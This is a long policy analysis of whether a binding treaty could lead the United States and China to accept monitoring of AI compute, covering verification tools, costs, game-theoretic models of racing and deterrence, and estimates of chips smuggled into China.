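# Whether a binding AI treaty could get the United States and China to accept compute monitoring

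## What would the United States and China be asked to accept, and what would it cost them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips, which companies keep by the thousand in data centres. The chips and data centres together are called compute, and compute monitoring means checking a country's compute to learn what it is doing with AI. It would mainly affect the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers have proposed that the two governments agree to declare or limit their most advanced AI work. There is no binding treaty on this, but some researchers want one. Unlike a political declaration, a binding treaty creates obligations under international law.

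Neither government would take the other's word, so an agreement would need verification, a way for each party to judge whether the others are complying. Satellites, signals interception and other methods that don't require a rival's cooperation, known as national technical means, can reveal that a large data centre is being built, but they seldom reveal what the machines inside are working on. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore concludes that rules about computation need the active help of the country under inspection. The United States and China would each have to give that help.

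### Why the checks would fall on chips

A frontier model needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone with access can copy data and algorithms onto a drive and carry them across a border, and an inspector could not show afterwards that no copy exists. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that draw power, need cooling and can be in only one place at a time.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), compute is necessary for training frontier models, can be counted, and can be withheld from someone who breaks the rules. The amount used to train these models roughly doubled every six months over a decade, the report says. Very few companies supply the hardware. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds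 the machines that print their finest features, as Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). A country that lost its supply could not build another in secret. China has its own chip designers, including Huawei, so a full count would have to cover Chinese factories too.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development. Compute monitoring is also called "substrate-based verification."

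Governments care about what AI models can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a compute limit that restricts capabilities this year may do little to restrict them in three years. Newer models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which requires no new training run that anyone could detect.

### Three grades of agreement

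The least demanding agreement would have each side declare its large training runs, which would give the other side warning, and otherwise carry on as before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a US-China version in which each government would announce in advance any run above a set amount of computation and ban undeclared runs of that size. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access when the two did not match.

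The promise is modest, but to verify the declarations a monitor might want to know how many chips a site holds, how they connect, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them, and something about the training job. Daley points out that this information would also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks lie, and which buildings serve national security.

A cap requires more, because each side has to prove that it did not commit a violation. Scher and Thiergart's approach is to locate the chips, set aside sites too weak to matter, and do "compute accounting" at the rest. Each remaining data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register, and the owner shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a violation.

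A high cap on the size of training runs is much easier to check than a low one, because larger runs use more chip-hours and are harder to hide. The chip-hours a run takes are its total operations divided by the number one chip actually performs in an hour. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations takes roughly 700,000 chip-hours, or a thousand chips for a month. A site with 10,000 such chips produces 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so leaving a tenth of one month's chip-hours unexplained would be enough to hide the run. If the cap were a hundred times higher, at 10^26 operations, hiding a run of that size would take nearly ten months of the site's entire output.

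The other side, or a trusted machine, would therefore have to inspect a record of everything that runs on the covered chips, including commercial and government work. Monitoring would also have to cover fairly small sites, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheater to do this, with perhaps 5,000 chips at each site.

The most demanding grade is a pause in frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model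 DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover training runs smaller than the one behind a model that is already public. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. That threshold is low, but at the rate above, even sixteen chips could reach the training limit in about five years.

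This draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would otherwise undo the limit on chips. Inspectors cannot count research advances as they can chips, so the coalition would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Under a pause, each government would give the other access to its buildings, machines and scientists. Existing AI services would stay in use.

### The tools, and how well they work

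Declarations are the simplest tool, and the others exist largely to check them. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's version, a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the cloud company confirms the notice before it gives the developer access to the machines. This is a small burden, but a declaration is weak evidence if the government is willing to lie.

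Counting chips means tracking each one from the factory to the data centre. This is easy for new chips but hard for the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. It could place only 15% of the world total in identified buildings, although it looked only for large ones and had no access to secret intelligence.

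In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors would follow agreed rules to count chips, look for tampering and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. Visits need not be the main form of verification. In an analysis of past treaties, AMC Insights (2026) found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect one another directly. It suggests that AI verification also rely first on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup.

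Engineers could also add monitoring devices to existing data centres. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a device that taps the network cable of a group of AI servers and turns the traffic into short digital fingerprints. The owner keeps the data, and only the fingerprints leave the building. Later the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a sealed system on the premises. That system repeats the computation and reports whether the computation obeyed the rules. Each side checks the other's devices with its own processors, so neither has to trust a chip the other made.

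Harack and colleagues think that devices of this general kind might take as little as several months of focused work to design and deploy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that a determined state could get round them until much more research is done. Both can be right, because a tap that is quick to build may not withstand the Chinese or American intelligence services.

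Functions built into the chips could in principle report more than any external device, including where a chip is, how much it has computed and whether it is running approved code. Some chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run agreed code on data that neither reveals to the other. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that new functions would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. A worse problem, Harack and colleagues explain, is that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Beijing would therefore have to trust that an American design held no hidden functions, and Washington would have to trust the same of a Chinese one.

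The last tool is a jointly verified data centre, which both governments would build, guard and inspect. Each could send secret material there for testing and receive only the agreed answer. It would be the natural place to rerun a sample of declared training work. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing of this sort "a tall order", and Harack and colleagues list a roadmap for building it as an open research task.

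In July 2025, Harack and colleagues concluded that rules on data-centre computation would not work today but would after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that training spreads easily over small sites, that algorithms improve fast, and that armies and spy agencies use the same kind of chips for secret work. Their conclusion applies to rules about what chips compute. Counting chips is already possible, so a rough form of the declaration grade is achievable sooner than the other two grades.

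Later assessments have added detail to this judgement without overturning it. Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments could control known sites and newly made chips, but that enforcement would first fail with hidden stocks. Satellites reliably find sites above about ten megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A ten-megawatt site could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in three days but would need most of a year for 10^26 FLOP, so missing smaller sites is a grave problem for a pause and a much smaller one for a high cap. Most recently, Chinese and Western researchers writing for the Safe AI Forum said that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

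The hardware is at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an August 2026 account by Amodo, an engineering firm in the field, describes a pilot on one rack of Nvidia servers. A second company, Lucid Computing, has fitted devices to racks in a research cluster and lets a government-funded team attack them. This work is useful, but one year into the five years in the Oxford forecast, nobody had yet committed the effort that the forecast assumes.

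### What each government would give up

A state that accepts monitoring takes on direct expenses, exposes secrets, loses business, forgoes capability and loses leverage.

The direct costs are for devices, inspectors, secure buildings and the staff to run them. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the annual cost of a US-China system. The closest substitute is the UN Scientific Advisory Board's range for developing verification hardware and producing it at scale. Estimates run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view of some experts that it cannot be done.

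Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept added devices only if they cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1%. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta forecast capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026 (EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026). For illustration, 1% of the upper figure is about $7.4 billion a year. This is a guess at what buyers might tolerate, and the equipment's real price could be far lower or higher. The spending figure is also a rough base because it includes things other than AI chips and leaves out every Chinese company and all the hardware the four already own.

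*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026 for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites around the world. Of that, €171.4 million goes to nuclear verification. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, $7.4 billion would pay for the whole regular budget about fifteen times over, and for the verification part more than thirty-five times. That is an enormous sum for arms control, but an industry that spends a hundred times as much on construction and equipment could afford it. Money alone is therefore unlikely to stop either government.

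The harm from exposed secrets is harder to estimate. These secrets include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods, customers' data and the location of military computing. Evidence that proves compliance can also help a rival spy on, target or outcompete the state that reveals it, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off. The tap and the sealed system are meant to reduce this risk, but they cannot eliminate it, and ending the treaty would not undo the theft of a model.

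Companies would bear the commercial losses first. Work would stop while engineers fitted devices, checks would slow the machines down, and customers might worry about who is watching. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. If the loss grows evenly with time, a ten-week delay would cost about 1% of the site's value, and slow inspections could easily cost a company more than the inspection equipment.

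Forgone capability means the models that a country does not build. A duty to declare training runs forgoes none, at least in principle. A cap gives up whatever larger models would have brought to medicine and industry, as well as to weapons and intelligence, and a pause gives up more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal gives up useful AI, cedes the American lead, risks leaking sensitive information and imposes losses on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could end in human extinction. A government that considers extinction much less likely would see the same drawbacks as a reason to decline.

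Both countries would lose leverage, which budgets and engineering papers tend to overlook. A state can keep its rival worried about how many chips it has as long as the rival cannot count them. Inspections would remove that advantage, and the loss probably matters more to China, which has fewer chips and more reason to hide how few. Washington has other sources of leverage, including its lead and its export controls on advanced chips, but it can trade each away only once. Both would also lose some freedom to act, because a government that has agreed to a cap cannot order a crash programme in a crisis without either breaking its word or giving notice that it intends to.

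The five parts increase at different rates from one grade to the next. Forgone capability starts near zero and rises steeply, but exposure of secrets is already high under a simple declaration, because monitors must inspect the same buildings whether the promise is modest or severe. A government could therefore find the mildest agreement a bad deal, since it would reveal a lot and get only a warning in return.

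Better engineering can reduce some of these burdens, but a government could still refuse a method that works. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude legal, commercial and sovereignty objections from their analysis, and Harack and colleagues make their five-year forecast conditional on political will. Daley describes the hardest case, in which a large enough lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage. Early warning would then help the country that is behind at the expense of the one ahead, and the leader would reject monitoring because it was effective.

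## When does a state gain enough from an agreement to pay for monitoring?

A government has reason to pay for monitoring only if the agreement is worth more to it than the monitoring costs. The agreement's value depends on what would happen without it and on what each side could gain by breaking it. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might continue.

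### Why both sides race

Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma. Each country either holds back or advances, so there are four possible payoffs. A country gets C when both hold back, T when it advances in secret while its rival keeps its word, R when both race openly, and S when it holds back while its rival advances. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the highest payoff, followed by C, R and S.

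*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the four. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in frontier development between a leader and a follower, which here would be the United States and China.

| | Follower holds back | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

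If Washington expects Beijing to hold back, it gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by holding back, so it advances. If it expects Beijing to advance, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by holding back, so it still advances. Beijing reasons the same way, so both end up with 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help because it does not change these payoffs. Monitoring can help because a state that advances secretly then risks being caught.

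The numbers come from a short list of assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4. Each country expects half of that control unless one of them breaks out and takes it all. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
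- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Mutual restraint is therefore worth 1.5 more to each side than a race. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of this and saved development costs for the other 0.6. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, so the units are arbitrary and the results are illustrations. The model can still show which assumptions an agreement depends on, and how strongly.

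### Strong enough to deter, cheap enough to accept

In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, measured in findings per month. At m = 0.1, monitoring would uncover a secret programme after ten months on average. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to comply or to advance in secret, without seeing the other's choice.

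A finding is useful only if it arrives within the response window, w, which is the time the compliant country has before the cheater's gain becomes decisive. If it does, the compliant country restarts its own programme and both countries get the race payoff, R; otherwise the cheater gets T.

The chance that a finding arrives in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is thinking of cheating compares C, which it gets for certain, with a gamble between R and T. It complies if

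e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C.

Rearranged, this gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

The term ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. A bigger temptation or a shorter window calls for more monitoring.

Monitoring must also leave each country better off than racing. If each unit costs η, a country accepts only when C − ηm is at least R, so the most it will pay for is

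m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan calls cooperation "supportable" when some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions for both countries. Together, the two conditions require a response window of at least ηξ/(C − R) months.

In the worked example, η is 27 and the window at the start of the pause is 12 months. The temptation is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383, so monitoring must produce at least 0.383/12, or 0.032, findings a month. The agreement is supportable because each side will pay for up to 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month, which is more than the minimum.

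This requires only weak monitoring. At 0.032 findings a month, a secret programme would run for about 31 months on average before anyone found it, and the chance of a finding inside the window is only 32%. That is enough because a state that cheats successfully gains 0.7 more than it would by complying, while one that is discovered ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had complied.

A nervous government may find this level of monitoring hard to accept, since an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. If Washington insisted on a 90% chance of catching a breakout in time, Gan's formula would require 0.19 findings a month, at a cost of about 5.2, which is more than three times the gain from cooperating. The unit cost would have to fall from 27 to below 8 for the gain to cover it. Monitoring may therefore be far too expensive for governments that want to be sure of catching a breakout,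 even if the agreement works for governments willing to rely on their rival's incentives not to attempt one.

Deterrence also requires that the victim would respond to cheating. Once cheating is detected, the compliant country can restart, for a payoff of 1.0, or keep waiting, for a payoff of 0.6. It restarts, so the threat is credible, but only because the example makes R larger than S. Even when every condition holds, monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each side does better by cheating if it expects the other to cheat.

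### Why the bargain gets worse with time

During a pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader has already developed. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy, so a follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If it cheated two years later, the capability gap would be the same, but the follower would have far more chips and would need less than six months.

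A shorter window requires more monitoring, and the cost uses up the gain from cooperating:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost of that monitoring | Left of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

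In the example, monitoring is worth paying for only while the window is at least 6.89 months long. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough and the agreement is supportable through month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that a cheater could not catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the required window is 13.8 months, longer than the 12 available on the first day, and no agreement is possible. Faster growth in compute also makes the last supportable date earlier, moving it to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months.

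If a government needs two months to restart after a finding, the date also falls to month 10.9. Gan assumes that findings are true and public. How quickly real governments could detect a breakout and respond is a separate empirical question.

In one variant, the two countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it. This makes restraint safer and therefore more valuable, which makes a breakout less tempting by comparison and delays the date to month 25.5. The extra time is more useful than it may appear because the inspectors would already be in the buildings.

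### What is left to cover lost secrets

On the first day, monitoring in the example uses up 57% of the gain from restraint. That is a large share for equipment and inspectors that would probably be affordable. If the unit cost covered only money, it might be much lower than 27. Gan's game nevertheless counts only resources. It leaves out the loss of security from transparency, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is rare.

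It is simple to add as a fixed loss. Suppose that each country loses an amount K by opening its data centres, whether or not it later keeps the agreement. K then falls equally on those who comply and those who cheat, so the monitoring needed to deter stays the same. The condition for accepting becomes C − ηm − K ≥ R, and the most a country can bear is

K ≤ 1.5 − 27m.

The last column of the table shows how large a loss of secrets each side could bear. That loss is about 0.64 at the start, or 43% of the gross gain, but only about 0.04 at month 18. A loss of 0.3, a fifth of the gross gain, would end the agreement at about month 12 instead of month 18.9.

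Timing makes this problem somewhat less severe. A government cannot recover a secret by leaving the agreement, so at a review in month 18 it should count only the secrets it would lose by staying. If most of the exposure happens when inspectors first arrive, the later limits matter less than the first one. But if every inspection reveals something new, as it might when laboratories keep changing their methods, the shrinking margin is a threat.

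The loss may also grow with the amount of monitoring, in which case it works like a higher unit cost. In the example, the unit cost can be at most 47 on the first day. Resources already account for 27, so secrecy could add no more than 20, and at 20 the agreement would expire almost at once.

Inspections could also do more harm than a fixed loss. If a rival learned the leader's training methods through them, it would catch up faster, which would shorten the response window and increase the monitoring needed to deter cheating. Nobody has estimated K for a real data centre, so the arithmetic cannot settle whether secrecy would rule out an agreement. It does show that a state could bear a smaller loss than the headline gain of 1.5 suggests and still benefit from an agreement.

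### Rivals that are nearly equal

Gan finds that an agreement is harder to negotiate between equals. A follower that depends on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with plenty of chips does not, and its own research speeds up as its stock grows.

| Case | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| Main example: follower's own research at 13% of the leader's speed | 18.9 |
| Follower's own research at 27% of the leader's speed | 8.0 |
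| Follower's own research at 42% of the leader's speed | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |
| Equal in compute and capability; a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |
| Equal in compute and capability; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal in compute and capability; an 18-month lead is decisive | 22.8 |
| Leader would win 45% of control in a race | 25.7 |
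| Leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, since the window needed would then be 3.45 months. If the two countries are also equally capable, a cheater takes the lead as soon as it starts cheating. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is not enough to win.

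The main example probably makes a US-China agreement look supportable for longer than it would be. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so a follower at 13% of the leader's speed has only 1.7% of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 5.5% of the world's frontier AI chips, and its stock would be a larger percentage of the American one. The second row of the table corresponds to about 7%. This rough comparison makes a last supportable date around month 8 more plausible than month 18.9, if the rest of the example holds. The assumed capability gap looks more realistic, since Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, and Gan uses six.

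Unequal stakes make the follower harder to bring into an agreement. In Gan's model, a pause preserves the share of control each country expects from a race. If the leader expects 60% and the follower 40%, the follower gains less from restraint, but a successful breakout would still give it full control. It is therefore more tempted to break out and less willing to accept the burden of monitoring. Both countries have to accept the same terms, so the follower's smaller gain limits how much monitoring the agreement can require.

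### How dangerous a race looks

The model is most sensitive to beliefs about the risk of catastrophe. In the main example, Gan chose moderate risks to calculate the payoffs. Two other runs take the risks from a simulation of AI development, so their results can be compared with each other but not with the main example's result of month 18.9.

In the more dangerous run, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A race between the two countries raises this to 80%, while restraint through a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3%. In the first months of the pause, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than enter a race that would probably destroy both countries. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually improves the odds of surviving a race, so that from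 month 6.1 the leader would carry out its threat. The agreement then holds until month 10.4 if monitoring costs the baseline amount.

In the milder run, full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe and a race carries 28%. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but restraint saves each country much less in this run, so even a 25% risk hardly justifies the monitoring. The agreement is supportable only to month 0.1, or about three days. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 5.3.

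A government that did not believe in the danger at all would be even harder to persuade. With all three catastrophe risks in the main example set to zero, C becomes 2.8, T becomes 4.2 and R becomes 2.2. The only gain left from restraint is the 0.6 saved on development. Deterring this government would take 0.10 findings a month, but it would pay for only 0.022. If either government held this view, there would be no agreement, however worried the other was.

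In models built on different assumptions, the outcome depends heavily on how great the danger is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time and have no treaty between them. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both possible, and when it is high, only restraint is possible. They think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

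*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argues that the race is so dangerous that a country would rather cooperate than win. In the terms used here, T falls below C. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Gan's ξ would then be negative, and deterring a government that saw the danger this way would require no monitoring.

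Both governments would still need monitoring for reassurance, since neither could be sure that the other shared its fears. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which each of two firms would stop if its rival did but suspects that the rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster is certain. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Early stopping holds again only when detection becomes faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than no improvement, although this depends on the model's assumption that stopping is irreversible.

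*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models each state's choice between pausing and racing. It assumes that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable when each state regards loss of control as at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Each state would pause whatever the other did only if that ratio reached about 8.9. Between those ratios, a pause and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.

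Roussel and colleagues believe that perceptions are moving in the right direction, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes governments have founded since 2023. This is weak evidence about what a government would concede. A government gives up very little by founding an institute compared with admitting a rival's inspectors.

Finke argues that fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency that they might otherwise have rejected as costly or intrusive. President Kennedy, for example, reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. The comparison with AI is reasonable, but leaders at the time had seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities. An AI catastrophe on that scale is still a forecast, and governments can disagree about it for a long time.

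### If the winner takes everything

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a belief, held by many people in Washington, that the first country to reach human-level AI will win the wider contest too. Goldstein and Salib, who consider the race misguided, write in Lawfare that victory might bring "absolute, unassailable military dominance" and that second place could mean annihilation in a war. This belief raises T and lowers S. A higher T makes cheating more tempting and so requires more monitoring. A lower S helps in one way, because a country facing annihilation would certainly restart after a finding, which makes its threat to restart credible.

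As Daley points out, monitoring cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. If a lead would become permanent, the leader's own C and R change too. Suppose the leader in Gan's example were certain to win an open race but expected an agreement to leave it with only half the control. R would rise from 1.0 to 2.2 while C stayed at 2.5, so the gain from restraint would shrink to 0.3. Deterring the leader would then take nine times as much monitoring as it would accept. If the leader also put the risk from a race at 30% instead of 40%, R would be 2.7, and it would prefer the race even if monitoring were free.

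This is the reverse of Gan's result for unequal stakes, where the follower is reluctant. Which side is reluctant depends on whether the agreement preserves the leader's advantage. A verified pause might preserve it, at least in principle, because both countries stop where they are. An agreement that only required each side to declare its training runs would let the follower catch up with better information than before.

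The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research group, doubts that a pause would preserve anything. It argues that China is behind in models and hardware, and that China's "net advantage" lies in slowing others while it speeds up. If China did speed up, the United States would receive S while believing it was getting C, and China would receive T. Monitoring is meant to prevent this. The institute also claims that AI is a contest over industrial inputs, which arms control was never designed to handle. That claim is harder to answer, because chips, factories and power stations would keep accumulating during a pause. This accumulation also shortens Gan's response window.

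There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would be so decisive. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not give a country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, T is lower and S is higher than they would be if a lead brought dominance. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating then benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

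*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that the benefits of winning may be overestimated and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage from winning makes a mutual pause stable at a lower level of fear. If the loser of a safe race gets 30% of what the winner gets, that level falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

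However, governments act on what they believe. In the same volume as Fearon, Karl Mueller points out that leaders who expect a rival to gain a decisive weapon may attack first, even if the weapon is a fantasy. Washington and Beijing may also hold different beliefs. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington so far appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Beijing does expect less from winning, it has less reason to cheat, and less monitoring would be enough to deter it. But Washington cannot observe what Beijing expects, so it would probably base its demands on what it fears Beijing expects.

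Cheaper monitoring helps only if both countries already prefer restraint to a race. A country in the lead that expects to win outright would need a further incentive, such as side payments or penalties.

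## Would either side cheat, and would it be caught in time?

An agreement between two governments that prefer restraint to a race could still fail if one cheats and the other finds out too late. The speed of detection is an input to Gan's model, but in practice it would depend on how a country cheats and how much hardware it had before anyone started counting.

### What each government would fear

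A country could break a limit on frontier development by leaving chips off its declaration or running them at an undisclosed site. It could also obey the limit and still reach the forbidden capabilities through better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in a little over three years. A cap of 10^25 would then allow a model that it rules out now, and monitors would have no violation to report.

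Washington would probably worry most about hidden chips, since China already holds a large smuggled stock, while Beijing would have more to fear from known American chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. A secret project big enough to use 5% of China's share would use less than 1% of America's, so it would be easier to hide among ordinary commercial work in the United States. American laboratories would probably also gain more from permitted research, because they start ahead.

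Private companies own many of the chips in both countries. A company might cheat without telling its government, and the rival government would find it hard to distinguish this from a state programme.

### How many chips has China not accounted for?

Smuggling gives the best evidence on undeclared stocks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip can count as more than one.) The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

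Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. The first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The middle estimates were 530,000 and 700,000. The two methods are not fully independent, because they share some of the same cases.

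The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is ever detected. Epoch assumes between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25% that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is a reasonable way to guess, but a government deciding whether to trust a declaration would want stronger evidence.

Other estimates don't narrow the range much. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At roughly one kilowatt per H100, that would power 1.5 million of them, near the top of Epoch's range. But their figure may include chips that arrived in 2026, and their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind it.

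Customs records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since two countries' trade statistics rarely match and some servers contain no AI chips. Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, a total it says almost certainly understates the real volume.

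Nvidia long denied that smuggling was happening. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first public acknowledgement. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. His admission makes the trade hard to deny, but its size is still known only from estimates.

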